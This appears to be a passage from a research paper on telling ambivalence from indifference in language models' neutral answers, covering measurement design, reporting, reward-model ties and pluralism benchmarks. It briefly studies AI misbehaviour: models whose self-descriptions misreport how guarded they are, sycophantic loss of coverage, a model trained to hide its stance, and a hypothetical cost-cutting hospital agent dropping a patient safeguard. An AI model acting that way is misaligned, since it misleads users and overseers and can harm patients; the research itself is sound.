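| Chose "little depends on which one wins" | 3% | 71% |
| Probes, favourable and unfavourable | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.0 |
| Classification | Ambivalence | Indifference |

The intervals come from the ten wordings. For euthanasia, the ten values of r have a standard deviation of 0.53, and the interval is

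6.5 ± 2.26 × 0.53/√10 = 6.5 ± 0.38,

where 2.26 is the standard multiplier for ten values. Even at the bottom of the interval for r, the limit for |k| is 0.25 × 6.1, or about 1.5, and k is well inside it.

The swing should equal f × r, where f is the share of one side that the prompts remove, so dividing the swing by f gives a second estimate of r. Suppose the team uses the one-sided topics to estimate f at 0.60, with a range from 0.55 to 0.65. Dividing the swing of 3.8 by 0.60 gives 6.3. For a cautious interval, the team divides the low end of the swing by 0.65 and the high end by 0.55, which gives 5.2 to 7.6. The whole interval is above 5, so the intervention also supports ambivalence.

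A third topic, such as nuclear power, might have an r of 5.2 with an interval from 4.7 to 5.7. Although r is above the threshold of 5, the result would be undetermined because the interval includes 5. Adding wordings until the interval no longer includes 5 would defeat the purpose of fixing the rule in advance.

### Whether the measures agree

Psychologists say a measure has *convergent validity* when it correlates with other measures of the same property, and *discriminant validity* when it does not correlate with measures of different properties. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces the distinction to Campbell and Fiske (1959), who also proposed a table for checking both at once.

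The ratings and the intervention can each measure two properties, intensity and net evaluation. The net evaluation from the intervention is the average of the two altered ratings, minus 4. These invented correlations cover the 60 topics the model knows. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which the team gets by correlating results from half the wordings with those from the other half.

| | Intensity, ratings | Net, ratings | Intensity, intervention | Net, intervention |
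|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity, ratings | (0.93) | | | |
| Net, ratings | 0.12 | (0.95) | | |
| Intensity, intervention | 0.64 | 0.05 | (0.86) | |
| Net, intervention | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.15 | (0.88) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomics, lists the rules for reading such a table. The reliabilities should be the highest numbers. The correlations between two measures of the same property, here 0.64 and 0.83, should be higher than any correlation between different properties, whether or not the method is the same. This table meets these rules. If the two measures of intensity correlated at only 0.20, while intensity and net evaluation from the ratings correlated at 0.70, the ratings would mostly reflect a habitual way of answering.

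The one-sided group needs equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable topics. If all its topics were favourable, high intensity would go with high net evaluation because of how the topics were chosen, and the table would fail for a reason unrelated to the measures.

With 60 topics, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.77. Much of that correlation could come from the difference between topics like park benches and topics like euthanasia, so the team should repeat the calculation within the 20 contested topics. The result will be rough at best, since with 20 topics a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77.

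The ratings and the intervention also share a weakness, because both depend on numbers the model gives when asked. The probes don't depend on those answers, so the team should add the probes to the full table. A second language model acting as judge is a poor substitute for them. In Contreras's study, models' self-descriptions on one trait, responsiveness, correlated at 0.53 with other models' verdicts but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same writing.

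### When the model reports conflict but its rating barely moves

Suppose the model rates abolishing the summer clock change (3.0, 3.1) and chooses "strong reasons for each option" 62% of the time. These self-reports indicate ambivalence. But the swing is only 0.4, which implies an r of 0.7, and the top of the interval is 1.5, so the intervention indicates indifference. Because the two results conflict, the rule classifies the topic as undetermined, and the team can then look for the reason.

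The team can first check the intervention by repeating the prompt that cancels the objections and asking for N instead of the overall rating. If N falls from 3.1 to 0.9 while the overall rating stays at 4, the model has taken the assumption into account, and trained neutrality may be keeping its overall rating at the midpoint. If N stays at 3.1, either the prompt missed the objections that matter or the rating describes the public debate. If the intervention also fails on the one-sided topics, the prompt is probably at fault.

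If the intervention works elsewhere and both probes read close to zero, the evidence favours indifference plus a learned way of describing controversies. The team may then write that the model reports ambivalence about the clock change, and that the tests found no strong evaluations behind the report. It shouldn't reclassify the topic as indifference, because it came up with this explanation after seeing the data. High readings from both probes would instead suggest that the evaluations exist but don't affect the overall rating.

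The consistency of the self-report shouldn't decide the matter. Contreras gave 25 models 300 questions about their own habits, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The self-descriptions were highly consistent, but their correlation with the human ratings averaged only 0.09 across five traits. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

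Self-reports still have some value. According to the figures in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, the two trained models in *Self-Interpretability* reported weights that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that guided their choices. Also, some mismatches aren't faults in the measures. Marks and Vollberg found that models' ratings of how outcomes would feel did not reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did.

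### What to report

A general checklist already exists. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, put candidate items to a panel of experts in two rounds and kept the 14 that more than two-thirds of them supported. For this test, a report should state at least the following:

- *Model*: the exact version, its source, all settings, and the dates of the runs.
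- *Prompts*: every prompt in full, including any system-wide instructions and the assumptions used in the intervention.
- *Thresholds*: their values, how and when the team set them, and any later departure from the plan.
- *Refusals*: their rate for each topic and measure, and the rate that ruled a topic out.
- *Order*: the results for each order of the options as well as the pooled result.
- *Scores*: P and N with intervals for every topic, and the number of undetermined topics.

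*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also advises keeping the complete raw outputs so that others can check how the team scored them.

The report should also name the language of the prompts, because the intervals cover only changes of wording within that language. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that eight models each reversed between two and six of their choices when they answered 18 dilemmas in English translation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that differences between languages persisted with other wordings and another questionnaire, but that their size, and sometimes their direction, changed.

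## What the difference changes in claims about pluralistic alignment

*Pluralistic alignment* is the aim that AI systems serve people with differing values without reducing those values to one. A model that gives balanced answers about euthanasia may seem to meet this aim. The developer's claims determine whether it matters if the model is ambivalent, indifferent or trained to be neutral.

### Three forms of pluralism

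Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
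- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

All three definitions concern what a model outputs. The table predicts how three kinds of model would do on euthanasia.

| Form | Ambivalent model | Indifferent model | Trained-neutral model |
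|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Can present every side | Can present every side, because it knows the debate | Presents every side if its training calls for that |
| Steerable | Can argue either side, perhaps with concessions to the other | Can argue either side | Argues either side or declines |
| Distributional, with the public split 50/50 | Matches the public if its answers split evenly | Matches the public if it picks at random | Fails if it always declines to choose |

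The difference between ambivalence and indifference hardly matters for a claim of Overton pluralism. A user who wants to understand the debate gets the same help from an ambivalent model as from an indifferent one. Developers can also train for coverage directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model, so good coverage is weak evidence about a model's own evaluations.

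Steerable pluralism requires a model to represent a requested perspective faithfully. If that means only that its answers fit the perspective, an indifferent model can qualify. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which examines decisions made on behalf of organisations, sets a higher standard, under which the model should adopt an organisation's policy and not merely imitate its results. In one of the areas it tested, models that were about equally accurate differed greatly in how well they followed the intended decision process, so accuracy alone would not have revealed which values each model was applying.

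Distributional pluralism requires a model to match the distribution of answers in a survey, so the ambiguity of those answers carries over to the model. If 30% of people choose the midpoint, a model that chooses it 30% of the time matches the survey, regardless of how many of those people are ambivalent and how many are indifferent. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) similarly argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that matching how often people give each answer does not show that a model has recovered their reasons.

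Developers sometimes want to claim more than this, for example that a model gives weight to competing values or will act on them in untested situations. Those claims depend heavily on whether a neutral answer comes from strong evaluations or weak ones.

### Two neutral models at work

Suppose two models both answer "neutral" when asked whether euthanasia should be legal. One is ambivalent, with P and N both at 9 out of 10. Its favourable evaluation is based on relief from suffering, and its unfavourable one on the danger that relatives will pressure patients. The other is indifferent, with P and N both at 1.

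A hospital in a country where euthanasia is legal now uses each model as an agent that carries out tasks on its own, and tells it to reduce costs. One optional expense that no rule protects from cuts is a private interview in which a nurse asks the patient about pressure from relatives. Another is a daily review that gets patients in severe pain seen sooner.

Suppose dropping the interview loses a tenth of N, dropping the review loses a tenth of P, and the money saved is worth 0.5 on the same scale. The ambivalent model keeps the interview because dropping it would lose 0.9, while the indifferent model drops it because it would lose only 0.1. The last row adds a model trained not to reveal its favourable stance.

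| Model (P, N) | Answer on euthanasia | Private interview | Pain review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (9, 9) | Neutral | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Indifferent (1, 1) | Neutral | Drops it | Drops it |
| Trained-neutral, favourable underneath (9, 1) | Neutral | Drops it | Keeps it |

This predicted difference is an untested hypothesis. It might not appear if post-training has taught all three models to keep anything that looks like a safeguard, or to cut whatever the user wants cut. Including an unrelated expense, such as a second proofreading of the canteen menu, would help detect both habits. N could also be low because the model expects safeguards against pressure to be effective, and so has good reason to keep the interview. The researcher should therefore measure the model's evaluation of each value as well as of legalisation.

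The closest evidence shows only that a model's neutral answers poorly predict what it does in another role. Radharapu and colleagues had two copies of a model debate a question over three rounds while a third copy decided the outcome. The models took sides much more often in debates than when they answered directly, and the deciding copy tended to keep its initial stance regardless of which models were debating. The experiment did not compare ambivalent models with indifferent ones.

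### A divided public and a divided model

An even split between "yes" and "no" can come from conflict within one model, disagreement among people or variety across samples. Three towns of 100 people might all split 50/50 on euthanasia if everyone had to answer yes or no. In the first town, 50 people firmly support it and 50 firmly oppose it. In the second, everyone is torn, and in the third, nobody cares.

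A model trained on answers from any of these towns learns to predict "yes" half the time. The prediction is accurate for the town, but it doesn't make the model ambivalent, just as a pollster can report a 50/50 split without being torn. Sorensen and colleagues explain that pretraining encourages this matching because it rewards a model for predicting each continuation as often as people write it.

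A model that matches the overall split may still misrepresent the people behind it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly.

Post-training tends to make a model's answers vary less from sample to sample. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' survey answers with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Gemma 7B, post-training raised the distance to the Japanese answers from 0.33 to 0.51, and to the American answers from 0.36 to 0.52. Nearly all the other models they tested also moved further from people's answers, and the models' answers became less varied.

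A base model may only be imitating people on each side, so we can't conclude that these models were ambivalent and then lost their ambivalence. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of the apparent loss of variety in longer answers to removing poor content and merging information. One answer from a post-trained model can cover what the base model spread over several samples.

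For users, it matters whether a model's variety of views appears within each response or only across responses. Chawla and colleagues note, in presenting their mixture of rankings, that a user receives only one sampled response. A model that argues for euthanasia in half its samples and against it in the other half may match the distribution of public opinion perfectly and still give every user a one-sided answer.

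### When the average reward difference is zero

Disagreement among people can also disappear during post-training. Developers train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses. This model gives each response a score, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Let the difference in reward between responses A and B vary from person to person, with mean μ and standard deviation s. If the differences are normally distributed and everyone has to choose, the share of people who choose A is Φ(μ/s). When μ is zero, that share is 50% whatever s is. A small s then means nobody cares much which response wins, while a large s means people disagree strongly.

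More detailed answers can separate these cases. Suppose people call the responses tied if their difference is below 0.5, report a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and report a strong preference if it is above 1.5.

| Illustrative case, with μ = 0 | s | Forced choices for A | Ties | Slight preferences, either way | Strong preferences, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares | 0.25 | 50% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
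| People disagree strongly | 3 | 50% | 13% | 25% | 62% |

These cut-offs come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied how reward models of that time scored responses that divided annotators, the people paid to compare them. The study used two collections of real comparisons. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. Preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the study excluded pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

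They then trained reward models, tested them on 500 new pairs from each collection, and asked a language model to judge the pairs. The first column of numbers shows the average gap between the two scores from a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. The other two columns show how often the judge named a winner.

| Annotators' responses | Reward gap, HelpSteer2 | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 | Judge named a winner, MultiPref |
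|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 1.57 | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Disagreed | 1.22 | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences both ways | 1.34 | 65.0% | 76.0% |

Both methods detected some of the difference between an agreed preference and an agreed tie, but they scored strong disagreement much like an agreed preference. The reward gaps measure distance in either direction, so random errors alone would keep the average for ties above zero, but they don't explain why the gap was larger for strong disagreement than for ties. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to favour one side of a divided public as if nearly everyone agreed with it.

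Zhang and colleagues also treated a smaller reward gap as a sign of disagreement, to try to identify pairs that strongly divided annotators. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards did better, and the best scored 0.65. That model predicted the share of annotators who would give a response each rating, then multiplied the shares for 1 and 5. This product is 0 if everybody rates a response 3, but 0.25 if half rate it 1 and half rate it 5, even though the average is 3 in both cases.

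Most of this disagreement had little to do with moral values. In the pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, the most common cause was the length or detail of a response, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. The results show that standard reward models miss strong disagreement, but not how often they miss disagreement over questions like euthanasia.

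Later work has confirmed that disagreement is hard to recover. Doubling both μ and s leaves Φ(μ/s) unchanged, so forced choices don't reveal the scale of either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough labels for the quality of single responses, such as "good", "normal" and "bad". *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tested how well models predict the spread of people's ratings. Their predictions correlated with the actual spread at only about 0.3 to 0.45, and the models did poorly at separating moderate from strong disagreement.

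Even a perfect estimate of s would describe disagreement among people, not conflict within each person. An annotator may be torn between an accurate but cold reply to a grieving user and a kind but misleading one. If this annotator calls the pair a tie, the data look the same as if the annotator were indifferent. To distinguish the two cases, annotators need separate answer options for conflict and indifference, like those Flanigan and Si gave their simulated people.

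### What a tie means

Researchers have become better at using ties, but they usually interpret a tie as meaning that two responses are about equally good. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces this interpretation to models of paired comparisons from the 1960s and 1970s. In Davidson's 1970 model, two items with merits a and b tie with probability

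ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)),

where ν sets how common ties are. If a and b are equal, this becomes ν/(2 + ν), and the merit itself drops out. With ν at 1, two excellent responses tie a third of the time, and so do two terrible ones.

Including ties in training still has practical benefits. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on generating video, reports that the standard Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs a sizeable difference in reward. A version that allows ties moves those differences towards zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) modified direct preference optimization, which trains language models on preferences without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs made the original method perform worse in translation and summarisation, but did not have this effect on the modified versions.

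Some tests of reward models now favor models that score good answers similarly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a set of questions with several correct answers. It checks that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. Equal scores make sense when a user asks for any prime number below ten, since nobody minds whether the answer is 3 or 7. But if two answers about euthanasia strongly divide people, equal scores would hide the disagreement.

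In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned the usual interpretation of draws in public contests where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the contests were draws. Rating systems like those in chess normally move the two models' ratings closer together after a draw. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws as they updated the ratings, predictions of later results, including draws, generally improved by a few per cent or less.

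Draws were 37% more likely than average on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. GPT-4.1 scored the questions for difficulty and objectivity, so those figures depend partly on its judgement. They suggest that many draws come from questions that any model can answer. Such draws are closer to indifference than to conflict, but a draw on a contested moral question might mean something quite different.

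### What the benchmarks can detect

Most tests of pluralism measure models' output, which is also what the definitions describe. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a form of pluralism and whose views were the standard. Some papers counted more than once, so there were 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and only 4 for Overton.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built one of the most detailed tests, OvertonBench. It covers 60 contested questions and uses answers from 1,208 Americans, chosen to be representative. For each of three questions, a participant wrote a short opinion, rated how well eight models' responses represented it, and voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on other people's opinions.

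A program grouped participants by their votes, and each group stood for one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if that group gave it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. For example, the question on gun control produced six viewpoints, so a response that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The score was only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it.

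OvertonBench can detect when a response leaves out a group's view, but not whether a model that covers both sides has strong evaluations of its own. An indifferent model that knows the debate well could get full marks. The benchmark may contain better evidence of ambivalence in people, because the data distinguish a participant who agrees with opinions on both sides from one who votes "neutral" on everything. A "neutral" vote alone could still mean either ambivalence or indifference. One of the six viewpoints on gun control, held by about 5% of participants, was that regulation is needed and that people have a right to own guns.

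Neutrality is a poor substitute for pluralism, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' coverage of viewpoints on 15 questions with an earlier measure of how politically slanted people found the responses. Models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the trend could easily be chance.

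Newer benchmarks use more natural material. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduces PLURALEVAL, which breaks real online discussions into claims and checks how many of them a model's response covers. Coverage fell when the prompt included the user's own belief. This can reveal sycophancy, but an ambivalent model and an indifferent one might both show it. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' writing with many individual human responses, without fixing the categories in advance, to find what the models fail to produce. Neither method measures how strongly a model evaluates what it writes.

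*POW* (2025) examines which political positions models will express when a task calls for them. Most of the models seemed unable or unwilling to express authoritarian left-wing or liberal right-wing views. The results don't show which, although a model that doesn't know a position needs a different remedy from one trained not to express it. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) recommends separately reporting a model's central position, the range of its outputs and its coverage of opposing views. That would keep readers from mistaking a neutral average for wide coverage, but it would still leave intensity unmeasured.

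Sorensen and colleagues also proposed *multi-objective benchmarks*, which report a model's score on each objective separately. If the objectives are values, these benchmarks could measure the two sides separately, as split ratings do. For example, a researcher could give agents the hospital's cost-cutting task, then give each agent one score for protecting patients from pressure and another for relieving their pain. Of all the designs discussed here, this comes closest to testing whether a model acts on both values.

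### The argument that only behaviour matters

Some developers may reply that a model's internal evaluations are irrelevant as long as it treats users well. The best argument for this is that a model can only help or harm users through what it does. A good divorce mediator may be torn between the couple's claims or may not care who gets the house. The couple needs a fair hearing, and a mediator who is too torn to move the talks along may serve them worse than an indifferent one. Requiring ambivalence could also encourage developers to train models to write "I feel torn", which would mislead users without improving anything.

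A further step in the argument is that if two models really differ in how they would treat people, some behavioural test will show it. Researchers could therefore test more behaviour, in more varied situations, and never need to decide whether a model is ambivalent.

This is convincing for a model that only explains debates or drafts arguments, and developers can support claims about those uses with output tests alone. It is less convincing for agents, because developers can test only a small share of the situations an agent will meet. Measures of P and N might help predict what the agent will do in the rest. The mediator is a reassuring example partly because professional rules and the couple's lawyers limit what an indifferent mediator can do. The hospital agent had no such limits on the two expenses it could cut.

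Researchers could test whether P and N help predict models' behaviour. They would measure both for several models on many topics, then give the models tasks in which they can easily sacrifice one value. They would make one set of predictions using only the models' ordinary answers and their behaviour in earlier tasks, and another that also uses P and N. If adding P and N doesn't improve predictions for new tasks, developers have little practical reason to care whether a neutral model is ambivalent or indifferent. If it does improve them, a developer who claims that an agent will respect competing values should report P and N.
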